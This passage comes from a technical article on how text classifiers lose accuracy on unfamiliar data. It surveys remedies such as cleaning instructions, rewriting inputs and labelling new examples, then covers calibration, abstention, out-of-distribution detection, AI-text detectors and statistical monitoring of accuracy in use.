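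The table gives the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over three classification tasks. The last row uses a model that the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA on 2,900 pairs of damaged and original texts.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.192 | 0.059 |
| Combining answers from several reworded instructions | 0.142 | 0.026 |
| Training the model to represent damaged and original instructions alike | 0.125 | 0.041 |
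| Repeated cleaning | 0.119 | 0.021 |
| Repeated cleaning by a fine-tuned model | 0.082 | 0.021 |

A relative drop of 0.192 would lower a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 72.7%, while a drop of 0.082 would lower it to 82.6%. A simpler repair, replacing unlikely words with more probable ones, increased Llama's drop to 0.214.

Most developers can proofread their instruction themselves, but the results suggest that language models are good at repairing typos. With repeated cleaning, the relative drop caused by typos fell from 0.077 to 0.015, while the drop caused by replaced words fell only from 0.174 to 0.125. Cleaning might also help with misspelled inputs, but these experiments didn't test that, and it would need at least one extra model call per text.

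### Rewriting texts in the style of the training data

When the new texts differ mainly in style, the developer can leave the classifier alone and change its input. Song and colleagues tested this with the following procedure:

1. Pick 16 random examples from the training data and put them in a prompt for a second language model.
2. Ask that model to rewrite the new text in the same style, changing features such as tone and sentence structure while keeping whatever determines the label. For sentiment, it must preserve how positive or negative the text is, how strongly, and about what. For toxicity, it must keep every insult word for word.
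3. Generate four rewrites.
4. Run the classifier on the original and all four rewrites. For BERT, average the five sets of probabilities and take the most probable label. For T5 and Llama 2, take the most common of the five labels.

The method needs no access to the classifier's weights, so it also works on a classifier that another company runs. The number of examples matters little. On AdvCivil, six examples worked about as well as 16.

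These are the accuracies before and after rewriting with a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2:

| Test set | T5-large | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (average of three sets) | 57.97% → 59.95% | 52.05% → 55.94% | 52.04% → 52.20% |
| ToxiGen | 65.78% → 66.63% | 66.74% → 66.42% | 65.89% → 66.84% |
| Implicit Hate | 63.93% → 64.37% | 64.53% → 64.59% | 67.69% → 67.94% |
| AdvCivil | 46.97% → 74.76% | 30.46% → 67.23% | 29.73% → 55.83% |
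| Restyled news | 89.01% → 91.11% | 88.57% → 90.33% | 86.80% → 91.53% |

Song and colleagues report that Llama 2's average accuracy on three toxicity sets rose from 53.65% to 63.54%. Nearly all of this gain comes from AdvCivil, the set of comments with added typos and distracting sentences. On the other two sets, accuracy rose by less than 1 percentage point.

The gain on AdvCivil is at least partly real. BERT must have caught at least 60% of the toxic comments after rewriting, compared with at most 37% before. Llama 2 must have caught at least 46% after rewriting, compared with at most 36% before. But 82% of the comments in AdvCivil are toxic, so it's a poor test of false alarms. Testing the same procedure on ordinary Civil Comments, where 92% of the comments are benign, would show whether rewriting makes the classifiers label more benign comments as toxic.

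A newer rewriter did better on sentiment, raising the averages to 61.25% for T5-large, 58.60% for BERT and 55.20% for Llama 2. One table in the paper lists this rewriter as Qwen 2.5 7B, and another lists it as Llama 3.1 8B. The same rewriter lowered T5's accuracy on ToxiGen by 3.6 points and BERT's by 4.2.

Song and colleagues attribute such losses to short texts that only imply hostility. Almost any change of wording can weaken the contempt for a group that a single sentence implies without an abusive word, whereas a rewriter can change much of a long comment without altering the insult.

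Some failures come directly from rewriting text to resemble the training data. In one case, the rewriter turned a tweet about a footballer with a tight calf into a complaint about a slightly defective product. In another, it replaced a news item about the Nigerian army with a product description. It also treated the song title "Stay Away" as advice to avoid an album.

Rewriting is also slow. Producing four rewrites took 2.6 seconds for a sentence from SST-5 and 5.6 seconds for a comment from AdvCivil, so processing 10,000 texts one at a time would take about 7 hours for SST-5 and 16 hours for AdvCivil. Compressing the rewriter to 8 bits lets it run on a smaller graphics card, and changed accuracy on SST-5 by no more than 1.4 points.

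### Does the gain show that style was the cause?

Song and colleagues interpret their gains as evidence that unfamiliar style causes much of the drop. But their procedure also corrects typos, removes distracting text and combines five predictions, any of which could raise accuracy without a change of style.

O'Brien and colleagues' paraphrases, which didn't imitate the training data, raised the same BERT classifier from 30% to 63% on AdvCivil and from 68.5% to 71.7% on SST-5. Song and colleagues' rewriting raised it to 67% and 73.7%, so plain paraphrasing achieved most of the gain on both sets without matching the training style.

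BERT reached only 52.79% on AdvCivil with the looser prompt, which lets the rewriter change details. This was lower than with plain paraphrases, so preserving the meaning seems to matter more than matching the style. For Llama 2 on news, even style-matched rewriting was hardly better than inserting random words, which gave 91.36%.

Another problem is that a strong rewriter may work out what a difficult sentence means and then state the opinion more plainly, which gives the classifier an easier text. With GPT-4o doing the rewriting, T5-large rose from 47.73% to 61.67% on DynaSent and from 50.07% to 58.15% on SemEval, but these gains may reflect GPT-4o's understanding of sentiment. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-3.5 scored at least 10 points higher than T5-large did with rewriting on both datasets when Yuan and colleagues asked it for the label directly. For anyone able to send texts to a strong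 model, it makes sense to ask for the label first, since that takes one short answer instead of four rewrites.

Madine applied rewriting to the training data as well as the test texts. A Llama model rewrote 9,000 Amazon reviews in its own words, without imitating any examples, and Madine fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rewritten reviews. The same Llama model then rewrote each test text once.

| Test set | RoBERTa on original texts | RoBERTa on rewritten texts | Best prompted Llama |
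|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 82.64% | 84.91% | 78.55% |
| DynaSent | 63.79% | 76.99% | 67.88% |
| SST-5 | 58.45% | 74.22% | 72.06% |
| SemEval | 40.21% | 67.22% | 63.66% |

The 27-point gain on SemEval is much larger than any gain Song and colleagues got on sentiment. RoBERTa also beat every prompted Llama, so it wasn't just reproducing the labels Llama would have given. Still, Llama may have made the sentiment in the tweets more explicit, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of changing their style.

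In another of Madine's tests, Llama 3 8B rewrote texts to resemble Amazon reviews and then classified its own rewrites. Rewriting lowered its accuracy on Amazon reviews from 74.22% to 50.00%, although those reviews were already in the right style.

To isolate the effect of style, one could ask the same rewriter for four plain paraphrases in one condition and four in the style of the training data in the other, with the same instruction to preserve meaning in both. Only the difference between the two conditions would be evidence about style.

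### Labelling examples from the new source

If annotators of the new source follow different rules, the most direct way to teach the classifier those rules is to label some of the new texts and add them to the training data. This also teaches it new vocabulary and weakens shortcuts that fail in the new source.

In Fomin's results, for example, the classifier scored 80.2% on deepset's test set after training on 546 deepset texts, and 77.7% without them. The test set has only 116 texts, so the 95% interval for this gain runs from about −5.5 to 10.5 points. The 546 texts were also only about 0.5% of the training data, so they had little influence on the classifier.

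Larger samples helped far more. Training on about 10,000 texts from jayavibhav, half of them malicious, raised accuracy on that dataset by 25 points. Accuracy on Mosscap rose by 20 points, but every Mosscap prompt is an attack with the same system prompt, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise the dataset. These figures don't show how many examples, between 500 and 10,000, are needed to get most of the gain.

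Prompting a model with a few examples from the target dataset does not reliably raise accuracy. Yuan and colleagues prompted three models with examples from either Amazon or the dataset they were testing. The dataset's own examples gave higher accuracy than the Amazon ones in only four of nine comparisons. GPT-3.5 gained 1.9 points on DynaSent and 1.5 on SemEval, while the first Llama model lost 5.3 on SST.

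A developer with 400 labelled texts can use all of them for both training and testing, as long as no classifier is tested on texts it was trained on. One way is to divide them into five parts of 80, train on the old data plus four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Suppose the old classifier gets 280 of the 400 right and the retrained versions get 304 right, correcting 44 mistakes and making 20 new ones. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.004, so this 6-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

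If the gain is small, there may be too few new examples compared with the old ones. Repeating the new examples in the training data, or fine-tuning on them last, gives them more influence. Either could lower accuracy on the original source, so the developer should retest accuracy on that source if the classifier will still be used on it.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
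|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the probabilities | Changed class frequencies | Follows from the arithmetic if the classes look the same and the probabilities are accurate | About 200 labels, no training |
| Prompt a general model | Harm from fine-tuning, or training data that is too narrow | Ahead by 18 to 23 points on SemEval, behind by 10 on Implicit Hate; the models are old | Usually more per text; results depend on the prompt |
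| Train on more sources | Shortcuts that work in one source | Large gains from some related sources, losses from others | Collecting data and matching labels |
| Use a robust training method | Shortcuts and sensitivity to small changes | No reliable gain from five methods on BOSS or seven fixes for malicious prompt classifiers | Extra training and tuning |
| Train on altered text | Typos and rewording | Modest gains in code generation; one method did badly on NLI | Low, with some loss on clean text |
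| Clean the instruction | Errors in the prompt | Relative drop for Llama 3 cut from 0.192 to 0.119, or 0.082 with a fine-tuned cleaner | A few model calls per instruction |
| Rewrite the input | Typos, distracting text and possibly style | Gains of 26 to 37 points on AdvCivil, 0 to 4 on sentiment with the Llama 2 rewriter | 2.6 to 5.6 seconds per text |
| Label new examples | Different labelling rules, new vocabulary and shortcuts | Unclear gain from 546 examples, 25 points from about 10,000 | Annotators' time and retraining |

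## Recognising unfamiliar inputs when the classifier is in use

Once a classifier is in use, new texts arrive without labels, so its owner can't compute its accuracy on them. The owner can still watch the classifier's confidence and check how unusual the texts are. These checks can signal a change, but they don't replace labels.

### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) calls a model well calibrated if a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct, so about 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence should be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out that calibration depends on the data, so a classifier can be well calibrated on reviews and badly calibrated on tweets.

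To measure calibration error, the tester sorts labelled predictions into bins by confidence and computes

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose 60% of predictions have an average confidence of 95%, and 70% of those are right. The other 40% have an average confidence of 65%, and 55% of those are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19.

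In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how this error grows on new data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on four tasks, including news topics and film-review sentiment. Each prompt lists numbered options, so the same model can handle tasks with other labels. After fine-tuning, they applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant T before the softmax. With two labels and a score difference of 4, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88% without changing the label. They chose T using in-distribution data.

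The new data was Banking77 (bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents), finance tweets with 20 possible topics, and MMLU exam questions. The accuracies are for the fine-tuned models.

| Test set | 0.6B: accuracy | 0.6B: calibration error, untuned → fine-tuned | 4B: accuracy | 4B: calibration error, untuned → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks (ID) | 78.5% | 0.178 → 0.018 | 91.4% | 0.084 → 0.038 |
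| Banking77 | 19.2% | 0.472 → 0.108 | 56.3% | 0.400 → 0.128 |
| Finance tweets | 38.2% | 0.582 → 0.114 | 59.5% | 0.375 → 0.167 |
| MMLU | 46.5% | 0.346 → 0.095 | 71.3% | 0.260 → 0.077 |

The fine-tuned models' calibration error was 0.02–0.04 on the original tasks and 0.08–0.17 on the new ones. Fine-tuning with temperature scaling still improved calibration on all tasks, because the untuned models were far more overconfident.

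A small calibration error doesn't mean that a classifier is useful. The fine-tuned 0.6B model gets four in five Banking77 questions wrong, and its calibration error is modest only because its average confidence is also low, at most 30%. That low average would be a useful warning, but selecting the most confident answers wouldn't help much. Even among the 5% of answers with the highest confidence on Banking77 and the finance tweets, 30% to 60% were wrong.

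Earlier studies found the same weakness. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites one in which calibration worsened on shifted data even where accuracy was partly retained, and another in which confidence-based estimates of accuracy became less reliable. Calibration also depends on the training method. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left Qwen3 classifiers so overconfident that their confidence was of little use, while ordinary fine-tuning gave better calibration.

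Models can be partly recalibrated without labels. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) prompted models to judge whether their own answers were correct, and used the probability the models assigned to "True" as a training signal whenever the inputs shifted. This cut calibration error by 56% to 78% on four small models, but a well-calibrated classifier can still be wrong most of the time.

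### Abstaining from uncertain answers

An owner can have the classifier abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, and send those texts to a person. The share of texts it still answers is called coverage.

Saeed and colleagues set an abstention rule using labelled texts from the original tasks and from two other tasks that stood in for new data. On half of these texts, they trained a small logistic regression to predict errors from the highest probability, its lead over the second highest, how evenly the probability is spread, and the number of options. On the other half, they tried thresholds from strict to permissive and kept the last one before the first failure. A threshold passes if the 90% upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered texts is below the target. For example, with a target of 10% and 100 answered texts, a threshold passes with at most five errors.

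They compared this learned score with a simpler one, the highest probability alone, on nine shifted datasets with three training seeds each:

| Model | Score | Coverage | Errors among answered texts | Tests above the 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6B | Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 4B | Highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
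| 4B | Learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The learned score is clearly safer for the small model and slightly safer for the larger one. But the average error rates are probably misleadingly low, because a dataset appears to count as having no errors when the model answers none of it. In one run, both models abstained on all of Banking77 and the finance tweets. In the same run, the small model answered 18% of the MMLU questions and got 27% of those wrong, nearly three times the target error rate.

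The procedure guarantees the target error rate (with 90% confidence) only for new texts from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A stricter target also needs more labels. When Saeed and colleagues set a target of 5% using only labels from the original tasks, the models abstained on nearly everything.

### The likelihood-ratio detector

Another approach ignores the classifier's answer and measures how unusual the text is. A language model gives every text x a probability p(x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare this probability before and after fine-tuning:

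S(x) = p(x) under the original model / p(x) under the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning on appliance reviews makes such reviews more probable, so their ratio is low. It does little for other texts, so theirs is higher, and the detector flags any text whose ratio exceeds a threshold. Here are two invented texts, with natural logarithms because the probabilities are tiny:

| Text | log p, original | log p, fine-tuned | log S |
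|---|---|---|---|
| Long appliance review | −100 | −80 | −20 |
| Short tweet | −60 | −62 | 2 |

The fine-tuned model's probability alone would make the tweet look more familiar than the review, because a short text has fewer probabilities to multiply. Dividing it by the original model's probability largely removes the effect of length.

The next table gives the detector's AUC for ranking unfamiliar texts above familiar ones. The last column gives the AUC when the detector uses a single model's probability instead of the ratio.

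| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B, probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.008 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDb) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.755 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.912 |
| Requests with 150 known intents (CLINC150) | Requests with other intents | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.821 |

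In the last and hardest case, the unfamiliar requests resemble the familiar ones in style and topic. An older method that uses the intent labels reached 0.982 there.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on legitimate messages only and used the ratio to detect spam. The AUC was 0.991 on Enron emails but 0.866 on text messages, where the fine-tuned model's probability alone reached 0.960. They suggest that deliberate misspellings make spam texts improbable even for the original model, so dividing by its probability removes the evidence that they are unusual. With a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the AUC was only 0.21 for short questions from a reading test, so the detector mostly ranked them as more familiar than the mathematics problems.

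Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models to predict the texts themselves, whereas a classifier normally learns to predict only the labels. A fine-tuned classifier therefore usually isn't already a detector of unfamiliar inputs, despite the paper's title. The developer would have to fine-tune another copy of the model on the training texts, without their labels, and run two extra models on every input.

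Comparing hidden states takes less computation. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the original Llama 7B to generate sentiment labels for SST-2. They used the angle between last-token hidden states to measure how far a text was from familiar ones. This detected texts from other datasets with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.947 when they used the highest label probability instead. Hidden states from the model before fine-tuning gave 0.990.

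Nearly all the unfamiliar texts in that test came from datasets for other tasks, such as translation and question classification. Liu and colleagues left out IMDb because it is also a sentiment dataset, but a sentiment classifier in use is more likely to receive new reviews than sentences for translation.

### Unfamiliar texts and wrong answers

A detector of unfamiliar texts can flag correct answers and miss errors. T5-large, trained on Amazon reviews, was more accurate on IMDb film reviews than on Amazon reviews, so flagging every film review would mostly have flagged correct answers. The review "Does the job" may look exactly like the training reviews and still get a label that the new annotators would reject.

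Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 texts and gets 200 wrong. A detector flags 300 of the texts as unfamiliar, and the classifier mislabelled 60 of those. The error rate is 20% among both the flagged texts and the rest, so checking the flagged texts finds no more mistakes than checking 300 random ones would on average.

Saeed and colleagues found nearly this result when they ranked answers by how far each text lay from the training data. The AUC for finding errors was 0.54 for the small model and 0.50 for the larger one, compared with about 0.75 and 0.80 for scores based on the models' own probabilities. Despite its faults, confidence is therefore the better way to find wrong answers. Distance is better suited to detecting that a new kind of text has started to arrive. In their simulated streams, an alarm based on distance detected 97% or 98% of complete changes of domain, typically within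 about 12 texts.

A change in class frequencies escapes both kinds of signal, because each text looks familiar and the model stays as confident as before. The alarms based on text or confidence caught at most 1% of these changes. Counting predicted labels worked much better. If O is the number of times a label appears among the latest 50 predictions and E the number expected, then

χ² = sum over labels of (O − E)²/E

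Suppose a classifier normally labels 80% of messages positive, so the expected counts E for 50 messages are 40 positives and 10 negatives. If it labels 30 of the latest 50 positive and 20 negative, χ² = 100/40 + 100/10 = 12.5. This is far above 3.84, the value that χ² would exceed by chance in 5% of single checks. Saeed and colleagues set their alarm level by simulation, because checking a moving window repeatedly produces more false alarms. With the small model, the test detected 95% of changes and raised an alarm in 6% of unchanged streams. With the larger model, these figures were 99% and 10%. Detection took about 36 texts.

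### Steady change: detectors of AI-written text

The text that AI-writing detectors must classify changes as companies release new models and people's writing shifts. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained small BERT-style detectors on sentences from scientific abstracts and from AI rewrites of them. A detector usually identified at least 89% of sentences by the model whose rewrites it was trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 70B rewrites identified only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b.

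Pangram, a commercial detector trained on millions of texts, had a similar gap at first. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram classed only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as written or assisted by AI, although it was nearly perfect on older models. A version of Pangram released in May did much better. Pangram's developers reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts at the time. Ren and colleagues can't explain the difference, but suggest text length and their own prompts and data as possible reasons.

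To isolate the change in human writing, researchers trained a detector on human text from 2010, as if language models had spread after that year. It recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, and 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the AI-written share of a collection gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was presumably close to zero.

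Ren and colleagues then adapted the detectors using unlabelled text. To catch a new generator, they start with sentences known to be human and an unlabelled batch containing both kinds. The method estimates what share of the batch is human, sets aside that share of the most human-looking sentences, and trains the detector to separate the known human sentences from the rest. It repeats these steps as the estimate improves. Because the AI sentences in the batch resemble one another, the detector can learn their common features without a label on any of them. (Rewriting each input in the style of the training data needs no labels either, but leaves the classifier as it is.)

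This method detected text from new generators nearly as well as a detector trained on labelled text from the same generator, and sometimes better. To handle the change in human writing, Ren and colleagues treated AI text as the known class instead. Recall was then 90.2% on human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% on those from 2020. Part of the advantage over the fixed detector may come from newer training examples, since only the adapted detectors received AI rewrites of abstracts from each test year.

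The method needs a batch of new texts and one class whose known examples still resemble its new ones. If human and AI writing both change, neither class meets that condition. The version that starts from AI text was also worse at detecting AI text. The same limits would apply to a phishing filter or a sentiment classifier. An owner who adapts one without labels still needs some labelled examples to check whether it has improved.

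### A monitoring routine

The owner should decide on an acceptable drop in accuracy before putting the classifier into use. If it scores 95% on ID texts and the owner accepts a drop of 5 points, accuracy in use should be at least 90%. Every week, or after every few thousand texts, the owner draws a random sample of all incoming texts, including those on which the classifier was confident. People label the sample using the labelling rules for the training data, without seeing the classifier's predictions.

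How many labels does it take to notice a ten-point fall, from a₀ = 90% to a₁ = 80%? The usual approximation is

n = [1.645 √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 1.282 √(a₁(1 − a₁))]² / (a₀ − a₁)²

The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of noticing the fall. Here n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4)²/0.01, or about 102 texts. Other cases need more:

| Accepted accuracy | Accuracy after the fall | Labels needed |
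|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 102 |
| 75% | 65% | 176 |
| 90% | 85% | 362 |

The owner could label 100 texts and raise an alarm at 16 or more mistakes. The exact binomial probability of an alarm is 4% if accuracy is still 90%, and 87% if it has fallen to 80%. These figures treat 90% as a fixed limit. Comparing a sample from before the fall with one from after it takes about 217 labels in each.

With a 4% false alarm rate, weekly checks would produce at least one false alarm in 88% of years. An alarm should therefore lead to a second sample of 100. Requiring both samples to fail reduces the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 8%, but the checks then detect a real fall to 80% only 76% of the time in any given week.

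Recall on a rare class can also fall with little change in overall accuracy. If 10% of messages are complaints, detecting a fall in recall on complaints from 90% to 80% requires about 102 complaints, which means sampling about 1,020 messages at random.

Saeed and colleagues had problems with smaller samples. They used 80 labelled texts to decide whether to accept a retrained model, and rejected updates that improved the 4B model by 2.5 to 7.5 points on finance tweets because gains of that size could have been due to chance. Methods that always updated the model ended about 3 to 7 points higher on those tweets. Abstention thresholds set with 160 labels were also unreliable. With one of them, the 4B model answered about 22 of 300 finance tweets and got 6 wrong.

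After a confirmed fall in accuracy, the owner can look for the cause, retrain with some of the new labels, and test on the others. With 75 labelled Banking77 questions, the 0.6B model didn't improve enough for the rule to accept the update. With 150, its accuracy rose from 18.2% to 39.8%, and with 300 to 46.8%, while accuracy on the original tasks stayed at about 79%. The untuned 4B model scored 55.4% without any of those labels. An owner who needed 90% would have to stop using both models on that source and send its questions to people.
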